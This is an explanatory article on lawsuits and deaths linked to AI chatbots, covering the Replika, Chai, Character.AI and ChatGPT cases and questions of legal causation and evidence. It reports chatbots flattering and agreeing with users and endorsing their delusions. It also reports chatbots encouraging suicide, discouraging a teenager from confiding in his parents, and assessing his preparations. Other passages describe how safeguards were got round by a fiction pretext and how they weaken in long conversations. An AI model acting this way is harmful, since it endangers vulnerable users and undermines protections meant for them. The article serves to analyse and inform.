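# Chatbots linked to suicide and violence, and how to weigh rare deaths against small harms to many users

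## What has been reported, and what it means for a chatbot to contribute

An AI chatbot is a program that holds conversations in ordinary language. The most widely used is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. People use it for schoolwork and office work, and some also use it for company or comfort. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of how common this last use is, ranging from 2 to 24 per cent. Well-known services such as Character.AI and Replika provide companion chatbots, which are built or used to play a friend, partner or fictional character.

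Since 2023, families, police and prosecutors have linked conversations with chatbots to suicides, killings and mass shootings, and many of the families have sued. It is hard to establish whether a chatbot contributed to any one of these deaths, and hard to decide how to weigh a small number of deaths against slight harms that the same products may do to hundreds of millions of other users. Both problems depend on what "contribute" means and on what the evidence can prove.

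### How a chatbot produces its replies

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network that developers train in two stages. In the first stage, the network processes an enormous body of text and learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from the ones before it. It later composes replies the same way, repeatedly adding a likely next piece based on the whole conversation so far. In the second stage, developers adjust the model to give better answers. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score sample replies and developers use the scores to make the model favor the kinds of replies that scored well.

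The scores are only a proxy for what the developers want, and the people who give them have ordinary human biases toward information that fits their beliefs and conclusions that comfort them. Agreement feels good at the moment of scoring, whether or not it is accurate or would help the person a month later. A model trained on such scores can therefore learn sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and flatter the user even when the user is wrong or at risk. Dohnány and colleagues call this a proxy failure and compare it to judging a scholar's contribution by counting citations. Users may make the problem worse by spending more time with the chatbots that agree with them.

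Long conversations add a further difficulty. Everything the user has typed, and every earlier reply, goes back into the model as material for the next reply. If a user voices a suspicion and the model endorses it, both messages make another endorsement more likely. Dohnány and colleagues argue that this can become a loop in which user and chatbot strengthen the same belief. They tested the idea with simulated users, so how strongly real people respond remains open. (Three of the authors work for Microsoft AI or Google DeepMind, which develop chatbots of their own.)

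A safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful replies or respond to danger. Developers can train the model to refuse certain requests or give the number of a crisis line. They can also run a separate program that scans messages for danger, blocks replies and passes accounts to staff for review. Dohnány and colleagues judge current safeguards probably inadequate. Developers often test a model on short, fixed conversations before release, while real conversations can run for days. Filters detect open talk of suicide more readily than a belief that grows stronger over weeks. Testing also can't guarantee safety, because people can type almost anything and a model can answer the same message differently on different occasions. In a 2026 update on its mental health work, OpenAI described new tests that simulate extended conversations. These address the gap between short tests and long use, though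 the update is the company's own account.

### The size of the record

Lawsuits are the easiest reported cases to count. As of 7 November 2025, the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World listed 13 product liability suits, which claim that a defective product caused an injury, in its *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025). Eight were against OpenAI and five were against Character.AI and Google. Seven of the 13 had been filed the day before. Fortune (2025) reported that those seven concerned six adults and one teenager, and that four of the seven people had died by suicide. The other three were alive and sued in their own names.

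On 3 February 2026 a judge in San Francisco brought twelve cases against OpenAI into one coordinated proceeding, including one by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025. A thirteenth was left out because the court had no sign that the lawyers had given proper notice of it, according to a footnote in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). By a hearing on 24 July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more, according to Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. The latest figure for the coordinated group is 33, nearly triple the original twelve, from The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), published on 1 December.

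Governments have also sued OpenAI. Eight state attorneys general filed separate suits on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states mainly allege that the company called its product safe without good grounds, so not every suit represents a death. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that British Columbia sued in September, and that OpenAI responded to the states by pointing to its "industry-leading age-specific protections", parental controls and break reminders, and by saying that no system can be perfect.

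These figures count different things. The coordinated cases include living plaintiffs. Of the five private suits that Bernard and Hendrix list for the same week in October, one is a proposed class action over the collection of children's data. A single event can also produce many claims. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reported 37 claims from one mass shooting in British Columbia, more than all the suits in the California proceeding.

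These counts are also not rates. A rate divides the number of events by the number of people exposed over a stated period, and nobody knows the number of events. For their *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), the psychiatrist Allen Frances and a co-author searched academic databases and the press for reports of harm between November 2024 and July 2025. They called the result "necessarily anecdotal" because no one had monitored such harms systematically, and they included both real events and tests in which researchers posed as users in distress.

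Counting lawsuits misses deaths where no relative read the messages or found a lawyer. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, said they went three months without information while the authorities examined his devices, and only later reached American lawyers. The count also includes deaths that would have happened anyway. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users by August 2025, according to a company figure that the plaintiffs quoted in their petition for coordination. Among so many people, many will die by suicide in any year for reasons unconnected with a chatbot. The rate at which an event happens regardless of the suspected cause is called its base rate. More users, more press coverage and more lawyers willing to take such cases would each raise the count even if the danger to each user stayed the same.

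### Five ways of contributing

The accusations in these suits are of several kinds. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) sorts those in the coordinated cases into reinforcing delusional beliefs, endorsing suicidal thoughts and providing information about self-harm. Edelson PC (2026), a law firm that represents the Raine family and plaintiffs in a mass-shooting case, further alleges that ChatGPT discouraged a user from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI failed to alert the police about another user. That makes five ways in which a chatbot, or the company behind it, might contribute to a death:

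- Supplying information: the replies contain facts or instructions that make a suicide or an attack easier to carry out.
- Encouraging an intention: the replies present a plan to die or to kill as reasonable, admirable or already settled.
- Confirming a delusion: the replies endorse or elaborate a false and fixed belief, and the person acts on it.
- Drawing a person away from others: the replies take the place of family, friends or doctors, or advise against talking to them.
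- Failing to act on a warning: the person reveals a danger, and no crisis referral, human review or call for help follows.

One conversation can involve several of these. The Habib family alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death to their son, which would be encouragement, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services after he expressed suicidal thoughts, which would be a failure to act. Lawyers often combine such charges. The states' examples, as Bernard and Hendrix summarise them, include "promoting, assisting with, or failing to discourage" violence and suicide, each of which needs separate proof. Someone who asked for information might have found it through a search engine anyway, while someone who received encouragement might have wavered without it. Inaction counts as a failure only if the company had some duty to act, and it matters only if acting would have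 helped.

The remedies differ too. Making a model less sycophantic should make it less likely to encourage harm or confirm delusions. It would do little to keep dangerous people from getting information, because a model can answer them correctly without flattering them.

### But-for causes and substantial factors

The usual starting point in law is the but-for test, under which something is a cause of a death if the death would not have happened without it. Applying the test means comparing what happened with what would have happened if the person had not used the chatbot, or had used something else. The result can depend heavily on which alternative is chosen. Instead of talking to ChatGPT, the person might have spent the night alone, searched the web, called a friend, or talked to a version of ChatGPT whose safeguards worked. A claim that the product had a defective design depends mainly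 on the comparison with that last alternative.

Several things can pass the but-for test at once. A man who has been depressed for years might lose his job, stop seeing his friends, and spend a night typing to a chatbot that agrees nothing will improve. If removing any one of these would have saved him, then each was necessary for his death, and identifying one does not rule out the others. It also makes no sense to divide the death into shares that add up to 100 per cent, because each cause was necessary for all of it. A company therefore cannot show that its chatbot made no difference just by showing that the user was already suicidal. His family would still need evidence that he would have lived without the chatbot's replies, however appalling they were.

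The but-for test fails when two causes are each enough on their own. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, neither fire counts as a cause under the test, because the house would have burned without it. Courts therefore also ask whether something was a substantial factor, meaning one real cause among several. California's standard jury instruction describes this as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. The two tests usually give the same answer, since California juries do not ordinarily find a substantial factor where the same harm would have happened anyway. They could give different answers if a person received the same encouragement from a chatbot and an internet forum, and either alone would have been enough to cause the harm.

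Both tests concern specific causation, which is whether the chatbot contributed to this particular death or attack. General causation is whether chatbot use changes how often such deaths or attacks happen across a population. Courts that hear cases about drugs and chemicals often use the term more loosely, to mean whether a substance can cause the harm at all. The answers to the specific and general questions can differ. Dohnány and colleagues note that some users report fewer suicidal thoughts after using chatbots. If chatbots contributed to some deaths and prevented as many others, the total would not change, but the families of those who died could still be right that a chatbot contributed. Proof that the total had risen would also not show which deaths chatbots had contributed to.

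### What each kind of source can prove

The best evidence of what a chatbot wrote is the complete log, including the user's messages and timestamps. The log can show who first mentioned suicide, how often the replies pointed to a crisis line, and whether the user passed off a request as fiction, but not what the user would have done without the conversation.

An accurate excerpt selected from a chat log proves that certain words appeared, but it is little evidence of how typical they were. Mathias Habib's father has said that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appear 32 times in three of his son's sessions. Anyone with the log could check that count, but it doesn't show how long the sessions were or whether his son or the chatbot kept returning to the subject.

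Complaints and company answers are weaker evidence than excerpts, except where they quote the record. A complaint makes accusations that no court has yet tested, and an answer is the company's defence, although the company can draw on data that no one else holds. Either is more credible when the side that filed it admits something awkward. For example, Edelson PC reports that OpenAI has acknowledged not alerting the police about a user who later carried out a mass shooting, and that fact is firmer than most because both sides agree on it.

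The strongest evidence of specific causation is a court's finding after a trial, because each side has had the chance to challenge the other's evidence. Earlier rulings prove much less. ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* describes how, in May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway allowed a mother's suit against Character.AI over her son's death to proceed on counts including product liability and wrongful death. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether the law would then offer a remedy, so the ruling is not evidence of why the boy died. The February 2026 order in California decided only that one judge should manage the cases together. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* still described the families as learning whether the law can hold the company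 responsible.

Research is the strongest source on general causation, though it is weak evidence about any single death. Experiments can measure how models reply to people in distress, and population studies can compare people who use chatbots with people who do not, but neither can identify a person who would have lived without the chatbot. Case reports from clinics describe individual patients but are weak evidence of general causation. *Technological folie à deux* reports that two of its authors have seen patients with emerging psychosis and mania whose chatbot use resembled the press accounts, but it also says that causality is difficult to infer from anecdotal reports.

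## Deaths and an attempted attack linked to companion chatbots

The first cases to draw wide attention involved companion chatbots rather than general assistants such as ChatGPT. In 2021, a young British man talked to a Replika character for three weeks and then went to Windsor Castle intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. In 2023, a Belgian man died by suicide after talking to a chatbot on the Chai app for six weeks. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after using Character.AI for ten months. The evidence is very uneven, since an English judge heard six days of psychiatric testimony about the Windsor case, while the Belgian case became public through one newspaper interview. Setzer's case produced a long court file but no trial.

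### Jaswant Singh Chail and Replika

On the morning of Christmas Day 2021, a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail told the officer he was there to kill the Queen, and gave himself up. He later pleaded guilty to three offences, one of them under the Treason Act 1842, so the court had to decide only his state of mind and his sentence. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) gives dates for his main chats with the chatbot, so they can be compared with his preparations.

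Chail told a psychiatrist that he had formed the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the Amritsar massacre of 1919. He had applied for military and police jobs partly to get close to the royal family, and he ordered the weapon on 9 November. He joined Replika and created a companion named Sarai on 2 December. The chatbot therefore cannot have given him the idea, though it may have strengthened or weakened his intention.

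The court heard that Chail exchanged more than 5,000 messages with Sarai, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*. The chatbot's replies, as Hilliard described them, were inconsistent. On 11 December, when Chail wrote that he would probably die, it said that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. On 13 December he asked whether he was mad or delusional, and it replied that it did not think so. On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it reassured him that he could. On Christmas Eve it said that it would never let him die, but also that the two of them would be united in death.

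Chail told the police two months later that the message of 11 December had stopped him. He said he was hiding in the grounds when he remembered it and walked out towards the officer. Hilliard accepted this, writing that Chail remembered what Sarai had said "and so he abandoned his plan". The account may be unreliable, because Chail had been seriously ill and stood to gain from having changed his mind, and Hilliard said that he approached Chail's accounts with caution. Even so, the clearest effect Hilliard described Sarai having on Chail's conduct was to restrain him.

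The psychiatrists put more emphasis on encouragement. Dr Brown, who treated Chail at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, thought a lonely and suicidal man would have been particularly vulnerable to the encouragement the chatbot appeared to give. Professor Blackwood, whom the prosecution instructed, thought the chatbot's supportive programming may have reinforced Chail's intentions. The two disagreed about whether Chail was psychotic, so their agreement here carries some weight, although both were tentative.

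Hilliard made no finding on whether Chail would have gone to Windsor without the chatbot. Nobody had asked him for one, and Replika's maker was not a party to the case. He found that Chail had become psychotic no earlier than September 2021, and that he was deluded in believing he was talking to an angel through the app. Chail had the idea of killing the Queen before he became ill. Hilliard sentenced him to nine years in custody, beginning in hospital, with a further five on licence. He reduced the terms because of Chail's mental disorder, but not separately for anything the chatbot had written.

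### The Belgian man and "Eliza"

La Libre's interview with the man's widow, *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023), made the Belgian death public. It refers to the couple as Pierre and Claire. Pierre was a health researcher in his thirties with two young children.

Claire is the source for Pierre's history. She said that he had become anxious about climate change about two years earlier, withdrawn from his family and turned to religion, and that for his last six weeks he wrote to a chatbot named Eliza morning and evening. She also described a crisis a year before his death, before he had used the app, when she persuaded him to go to an emergency department. The psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to keep or treat him. Claire is convinced that without Eliza he would still be alive, and according to the newspaper, a psychiatrist whom Pierre saw from time to time felt the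 same. Although both knew him, they could not know what he would have done without the app.

The chats are better evidence, because the newspaper's journalists read them. They reported that Eliza almost always agreed with Pierre's reasoning. When he worried about his wife and children, Eliza told him they were dead. It also wrote that the two of them would live "as one person, in paradise". At some point he suggested sacrificing himself if Eliza would look after the planet. In the final exchange, the chatbot asked why, if he wanted to die, he had not done so sooner, and whether he still wanted to join it. This is encouragement on almost any reading. But the newspaper printed only a selection from six weeks of messages, and other replies may have discouraged him, as some of Sarai's discouraged its user.

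Early reports disagreed about the technology behind Eliza. La Libre reported that it used ChatGPT's technology, while Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'* named GPT-J, an open-source alternative to an older OpenAI model. Motherboard, Vice's technology section, reported that Chai had trained its own version of an open-source model. The difference matters for responsibility because the company that tuned the model also chose how its characters would behave.

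Chai's co-founder, William Beauchamp, told Motherboard that the company had hurried to add a notice after hearing of the death. The notice would show supportive text when a user discussed something unsafe. This suggests the safeguard was fairly easy to build, though it might not have saved Pierre. But when Motherboard tried the app, the chatbot described ways of dying by suicide with very little prompting.

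### Sewell Setzer III and Character.AI

Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in October 2024. She also sued its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired both men. Garcia told the story to a US Senate committee in *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025) and attached several court documents, including Judge Anne Conway's summary of the complaint. The following account is what Garcia alleged, and no court has tested it.

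Character.AI offers thousands of characters, many of them written by users. Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023 and talked mostly to characters from the fantasy series *Game of Thrones*, especially one based on Daenerys Targaryen. He used invented names, such as Daenero. Some of the chats were romantic and some sexual. According to the complaint, he was addicted within a couple of months. He spent more time alone in his room, gave up basketball, and wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the character he felt he had fallen in love with. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media.

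On 23 February 2024 Sewell's parents took away his phone because of his behaviour and mental health. Five days later he found it, wrote to the Daenerys character, and died soon afterwards.

These events fit several explanations. The app may have made him ill, he may have turned to it because he was becoming ill, or his use of it and his illness may have worsened each other. Losing the phone could have hurt because it cut him off from the character, or for reasons any 14-year-old would recognise. The one professional who might have told these possibilities apart did not know the most important fact.

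In their last exchange, Sewell promised to come home to the character, and the chatbot, replying as the character, asked him to do so as soon as possible. When he asked what it would say if he could come home right now, it replied, "please do my sweet king". Garcia understands this as urging her son to die. On her reading, "home" meant death and the reply approved his plan to kill himself.

The words also make sense inside the story, where a queen asks an absent lover to return, and Sewell had been absent for five days. An earlier exchange in the complaint supports this reading, because he promised the character that he would "keep living" while trying to get back to her, so returning to her and staying alive went together. But the complaint also alleges that characters had discussed suicide with him, and Garcia testified that he had confided suicidal thoughts. "Come home" looks much more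 dangerous in light of those messages. The published excerpts do not show how many of them the model was still processing on the last night.

Choosing between the readings would not settle whether the reply contributed to Sewell's death or whether the app was badly designed. Whether it contributed depends on what Sewell took it to mean and whether he would have acted without it. He had promised to come home before the character asked him to. The design question depends on what a careful company would have built for users his age, because even a reply that fits the scene can be a terrible thing to send to a child in danger.

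Garcia's lawyers thought their best evidence on causation was another message, which Sewell sent to the character minutes before he died. In a September 2025 filing, they called it "powerful evidence of the causal link". The message is blacked out in the public copy of the filing, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the evidence is. Garcia testified that she had not been allowed to read her son's final words either, because the company claimed them as trade secrets.

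Much of her case concerned the app's design rather than any single reply. The characters stuttered, wrote "uhm" and displayed typing dots, and many claimed to be real people. Some claimed to be licensed therapists. The company did not verify users' ages, and the app was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024. Users could not block indecent content. Garcia also testified that the app did not alert an adult when Sewell wrote about suicide, and that the character never told him to talk to a person. Her case therefore compared the app with one that would have checked his age or broken character when he mentioned suicide.

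The company asked Conway to dismiss the suit, arguing that Garcia should lose even if everything she alleged was true. Its main argument was that the US First Amendment, which protects free speech, bars such claims. Courthouse News reported that the company likened the suit to earlier ones that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons and Dragons. The company also argued that Character.AI is a service, so the law on defective products does not apply, and that it had no legal duty to prevent a user's suicide. In public it said that it cared deeply about users' safety and wanted to provide a space that is "engaging and safe", according to an Associated Press report that the Free Speech Center carried.

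### The ruling in Garcia v. Character Technologies

Conway let most of the claims go forward on 21 May 2025. She dealt with the speech argument in two steps, first deciding that the company could rely on its users' First Amendment right to receive speech, because sellers may sometimes defend their customers' rights. She cited a beer vendor whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law against selling beer to young men.

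Conway next considered whether a chatbot's output is speech at all, and wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that it is "at this stage". The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment covers. The Supreme Court protected games because they communicate ideas through features such as plot and dialogue, and in Conway's view the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model do the same. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human has chosen to express something when a platform leaves its moderation to an AI tool.

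The ruling was narrower than some of the coverage suggested. Courthouse News reported that Conway said language models are not speech, but she left the question open for a later stage of the case. In its motion, quoted by the think tank AEI, the company cited consistent decisions dismissing negligence and product claims over speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. If the chatbot's output counted as speech, those precedents might have ended most of the suit before anyone examined the evidence.

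Garcia argued that speech requires an intention to convey something, and that language models "have no intentions in the sense that humans do", as the National Constitution Center quotes her. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, filed a brief supporting her view that the models' outputs are not protected speech. The company replied that courts look for such an intention only when deciding whether conduct, such as burning a flag, counts as expression, and not when the speech is in words. Conway agreed that the test applies only to conduct but still thought that speech must express something.

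The legal scholar Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thought her plainly wrong. He wrote that stringing words together is speech, and that the sensible question was who the speaker was. He also thought the company had weakened its case by relying on the listener's right to receive speech, since this listener was allegedly addicted to what he received and used it to harm himself. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, urged higher courts to step in early. Goldman's point about the meaning of "speech" is hard to answer, but it doesn't solve Barrett's problem. The protection of speech usually starts from a person who has something to say, and no employee of Character Technologies wrote or read the reply that Sewell received.

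Conway held that Character.AI is a product so far as the claims arise from defects in the app, such as the missing age check, and not from ideas expressed within it. Goldman called this distinction illusory, arguing that nobody can describe the app's defects without describing what the app does. The line is hardest to draw in role-play, where a character that never breaks role is both a design choice by the company and the content of the conversation.

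Conway also found that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and were in a position to control that risk, which was enough for a negligence claim. She allowed claims against Google as a component maker and for allegedly aiding the company's conduct, but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

### The settlement and the changes for minors

The case ended before any court examined why Sewell died. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the parties told the court on 7 January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the suit, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause. KION reported that the agreement covered the company, both founders and Google, and that the defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado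 and Texas. Jamaica Gleaner (2026) noted that the documents did not disclose the terms, which still needed judges' approval. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings.

A settlement is poor evidence of causation, because a company can have good reasons to pay even if it expects to win. Suppose it sees a one-in-five chance of losing 50 million dollars at trial and expects to spend 5 million on its defence. Going to trial would cost it 15 million on average, so any smaller settlement saves money. Settling also avoids public testimony from its founders and the risk of a damaging precedent. A family may settle to avoid risk too, since it could lose the whole case on the speech question alone. The court had given both sides until May 2026 to collect evidence, and neither had finished. Because they settled, no appeal court would review Conway's ruling in this case.

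Character.AI had meanwhile changed its product. When the suit became public in October 2024, the company announced a pop-up that would direct users who mentioned suicide or self-harm to a crisis line. In December it described a separate, more cautious model for teenagers, and in 2025 it added tools that show parents how their children use the app. The largest change came in October 2025, when the company said it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November, limit them to two hours of it a day until then, and begin checking users' ages. Teenagers could still use other features, such as making videos and stories.

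These steps show that the company could offer Character.AI without the feature at the centre of the complaint. They do not prove that the earlier version caused any deaths. American courts generally refuse to treat later repairs as proof of an earlier defect, partly to avoid discouraging companies from making them.

### Whether role-play itself creates the risk

One explanation of these cases is that the chatbot stays in character after the user has stopped role-playing. On Character.AI, the model generates replies that fit both a description of the character and the conversation so far. In a tragic romance, lovers beg each other to come home and promise to be together after death. The model is unlikely to interrupt such a scene with a crisis line number unless the developers have trained it to break character or a separate program steps in. The model also has only the text to go on, and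 a user who is role-playing can type the same sentence as a user in danger.

Sewell's last exchange fits this account well. The chatbot's reply would be unremarkable in fan fiction but alarming from anyone who knew that a real boy was thinking about suicide.

The other two cases fit less well. Chail's companion did break character. On 18 December 2021 he suggested that it loved him only because of its programming, and it replied, "I'm a robot through and through". The next day it assured him that the love was real, and he carried on as before. Hilliard saw merit in one psychiatrist's view that Chail tested reality in this way but did not accept the results. One admission, contradicted the next day, is weak evidence about whether honesty helps, but it suggests that breaking the illusion once may achieve little with someone who is already deluded. The reply that Chail credited with stopping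 him also came from this companion, during the same relationship.

Pierre's conversations began as a rational discussion of overpopulation and economic growth but later turned mystical, while the chatbot kept agreeing with him. Sycophancy explains that drift at least as well as role-play does. It also doesn't require a fictional character, according to later lawsuits over ChatGPT, including the one over Adam Raine's death.

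Role-play with chatbots does not usually end in disaster. According to Garcia's lawyers, nearly two million people a day used Character.AI in 2023, spending an average of two hours on it. Nearly all of that time passed without a death, but these figures don't measure the risk to the few users who were already suicidal.

On this evidence, role-play is neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm. It more likely hides danger by giving innocent meanings to words that would otherwise prompt a question. Researchers could test this by sending the same ambiguous messages to one model with and without a character to play, and counting how often it checks on the user's safety. If it checks less often when playing a character, the remedy would be a program that can interrupt the story for users of any age. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat covers only minors, so it would not have applied to Chail,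 who was 19, or Pierre, a father in his thirties.

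## Adam Raine and the coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT, an ordinary assistant rather than a companion chatbot, for schoolwork in September 2024. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, found the conversations when they searched his devices, and in August they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. No court has yet ruled on why Adam died. Both sides rely on the same chat history, so the case is a good test of what can be proved from a chat log.

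### What the Raines allege and what OpenAI answered

The Raines set out their case in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, which quotes many of Adam's messages with ChatGPT. At first he asked about geometry, chemistry and the rules for young drivers. In late 2024 he wrote that he felt lonely and empty, and that his dog and his grandmother had died. In December he wrote that it calmed him to know he could end his life, and ChatGPT replied that many anxious people find solace in imagining an "escape hatch". The Raines allege that ChatGPT began to discuss methods with him in January, and that by March he was using it for nearly four hours a day. He told ChatGPT about four suicide attempts between 22 March and 4 April.

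In several of the quoted replies, ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family. After he had a difficult talk with his mother, it told him it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about his pain. When he wrote that he wanted to leave signs of his plan out so that someone would find them and stop him, it asked him not to. It later told him he did not owe his parents his survival, and offered to help him write to them. In the final conversation, he sent a photograph of his preparations, and it assessed them. The Raines therefore accuse OpenAI of four of the five kinds of contribution, all except confirming a delusion.

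OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. According to Claims Journal (2025), the company said that the full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. It said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from several years before he first used it. According to the filing, as quoted by PC Gamer, Adam had also written that he "repeatedly reached out to people" he trusted and that they ignored him. OpenAI added that Adam said he had found detailed information on a website and through another AI service.

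The company also argued that Adam had misused the product. Gizmodo lists the rules OpenAI said he had broken: minors need a parent's permission, nobody may use ChatGPT for self-harm, and users may not bypass its safeguards. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), a statement published the same day, OpenAI promised care and transparency in such cases and objected that the Raines had quoted "selective portions" of the chats.

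### How both accounts can fit the same logs

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The Raines concede that ChatGPT answered Adam's explicit statements of intent with "gentle suggestions to reach out for help" before it went on talking. They also quote him writing that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, the history OpenAI relies on. OpenAI's misuse defence only makes sense if he got answers its safeguards should have stopped.

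Whether 100 referrals is a lot depends on the comparison. The Raines say Adam's use had reached more than 300 messages a day by April, so 100 is about a third of one day's messages, though many of those may have needed no referral. They also say that OpenAI's moderation software, which scores messages for signs of danger, flagged 377 of his for self-harm. That would be more than one referral for every four flagged messages. Neither comparison shows whether the referrals came when he was in most danger, or what came after them. If a reply gave a crisis line and then the answer he had asked for, both sides could cite it, OpenAI as a referral and the Raines as help with his plan.

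The Raines' own totals and dates need similar care. By their count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and Adam 213 times, but ChatGPT's total would include replies that named a suicide hotline. They also date the exchange about what Adam owed his parents to five days before his death in one passage and to the day before his death in another.

The complete log, with timestamps, would settle some of this, including who first introduced the pretence of fiction. OpenAI says Adam got round the safeguards by claiming to be building a character. But in the exchange the Raines quote, ChatGPT offered to help if he was asking for a piece of writing, and he then said that he was. If fiction had not come up before, ChatGPT suggested the way round its own safeguard. If he had been using the excuse for weeks, OpenAI's account is stronger, although ChatGPT had also received many messages in which he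 was plainly writing about himself.

The log might also show whether he already had the information from elsewhere when he asked for it, but not what OpenAI knew. The Raines cite danger scores for individual messages, including zero for the final photograph. A trial would have to establish whether OpenAI's software produced these scores during the conversations or someone ran the messages through it later.

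The timing of Adam's death is some evidence of what he would have done without ChatGPT. Four days before he died, he wrote that he wanted to wait until the first day of school, and in their last conversation ChatGPT referred to 1 August as his date. He died nearly four months before then. The Raines can argue that ChatGPT brought the date forward, because they say it coached him on the night of that conversation in taking alcohol from his parents without waking them. OpenAI can reply that he had made four attempts in the preceding weeks, so the August date was never firm.

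### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post called *Helping people when they need it most*. The company acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It wrote that ChatGPT might correctly give a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages offer an answer that goes against its safeguards. This admission is about ChatGPT in general and doesn't establish that its safeguards degraded in Adam's case.

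The Raines also cite the technical report that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100 per cent on handling requests for self-harm instructions in single-question tests, but 73.5 per cent in conversations of several turns. Length may not explain the whole drop, because the longer tests may also have contained harder requests.

One likely reason safeguards degrade in long conversations is that developers have relied heavily on short examples in safety training, so the model has had less training in refusing after hundreds of messages. Another is that, after weeks of intimate conversation, the developer's instructions and the user's first warning make up a tiny part of the text the model uses to generate each reply. The oldest messages can drop out altogether, since a model can process only a limited amount of text at once.

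The model also continues patterns it finds in the conversation. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic, a rival AI company, filled prompts with invented exchanges in which an assistant answered harmful questions. The more exchanges they included, the more often the model answered a real harmful question at the end. A user who has received dozens of borderline answers may unintentionally create a milder version of this pattern.

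Long use is risky even if safeguards don't weaken during a conversation. If a safeguard has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on each dangerous message, the probability of at least one failure over 3,000 such messages is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. Researchers could separate the effect of repetition from that of weakening safeguards by sending the same message early and late in otherwise identical conversations. If the failure rates matched, the problem would be repetition, and better training for long conversations would not be enough to fix it.

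The Raines call the talk of degradation a distraction, although they also rely on it. They mainly blame changes to ChatGPT's rules. Under guidelines from 2022, it had to refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, which required the model to let distressed users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 the company left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and moved it to a section on risky situations, but still forbade the model to encourage or enable it.

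The Raines read the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but its wording is narrower. A teenager who writes that he feels hopeless, for example, is not asking for content that promotes self-harm. The later rules also prohibited many of the replies Adam received, so the rule changes explain why ChatGPT kept talking to him better than why it helped with his plans. The Raines also quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but the admission was about an update released in late April 2025, after Adam's death.

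### Defect, warning and negligence

OpenAI disputes that product liability law applies to ChatGPT, which its filings call "a software-based service". National Law Review notes that courts have split over whether that law applies to social media. If OpenAI wins this point, the families would lose their strict liability claims but could still argue that the company was negligent. Judge Conway treated Character.AI as a product in the Garcia case, but a Florida federal court's ruling does not bind a judge in California.

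Under strict liability, a family has to prove that the design was defective and contributed to the harm, but not that the company was careless. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in a foreseeable way, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Under the risk-benefit test, once the family shows that the design contributed to the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits were greater.

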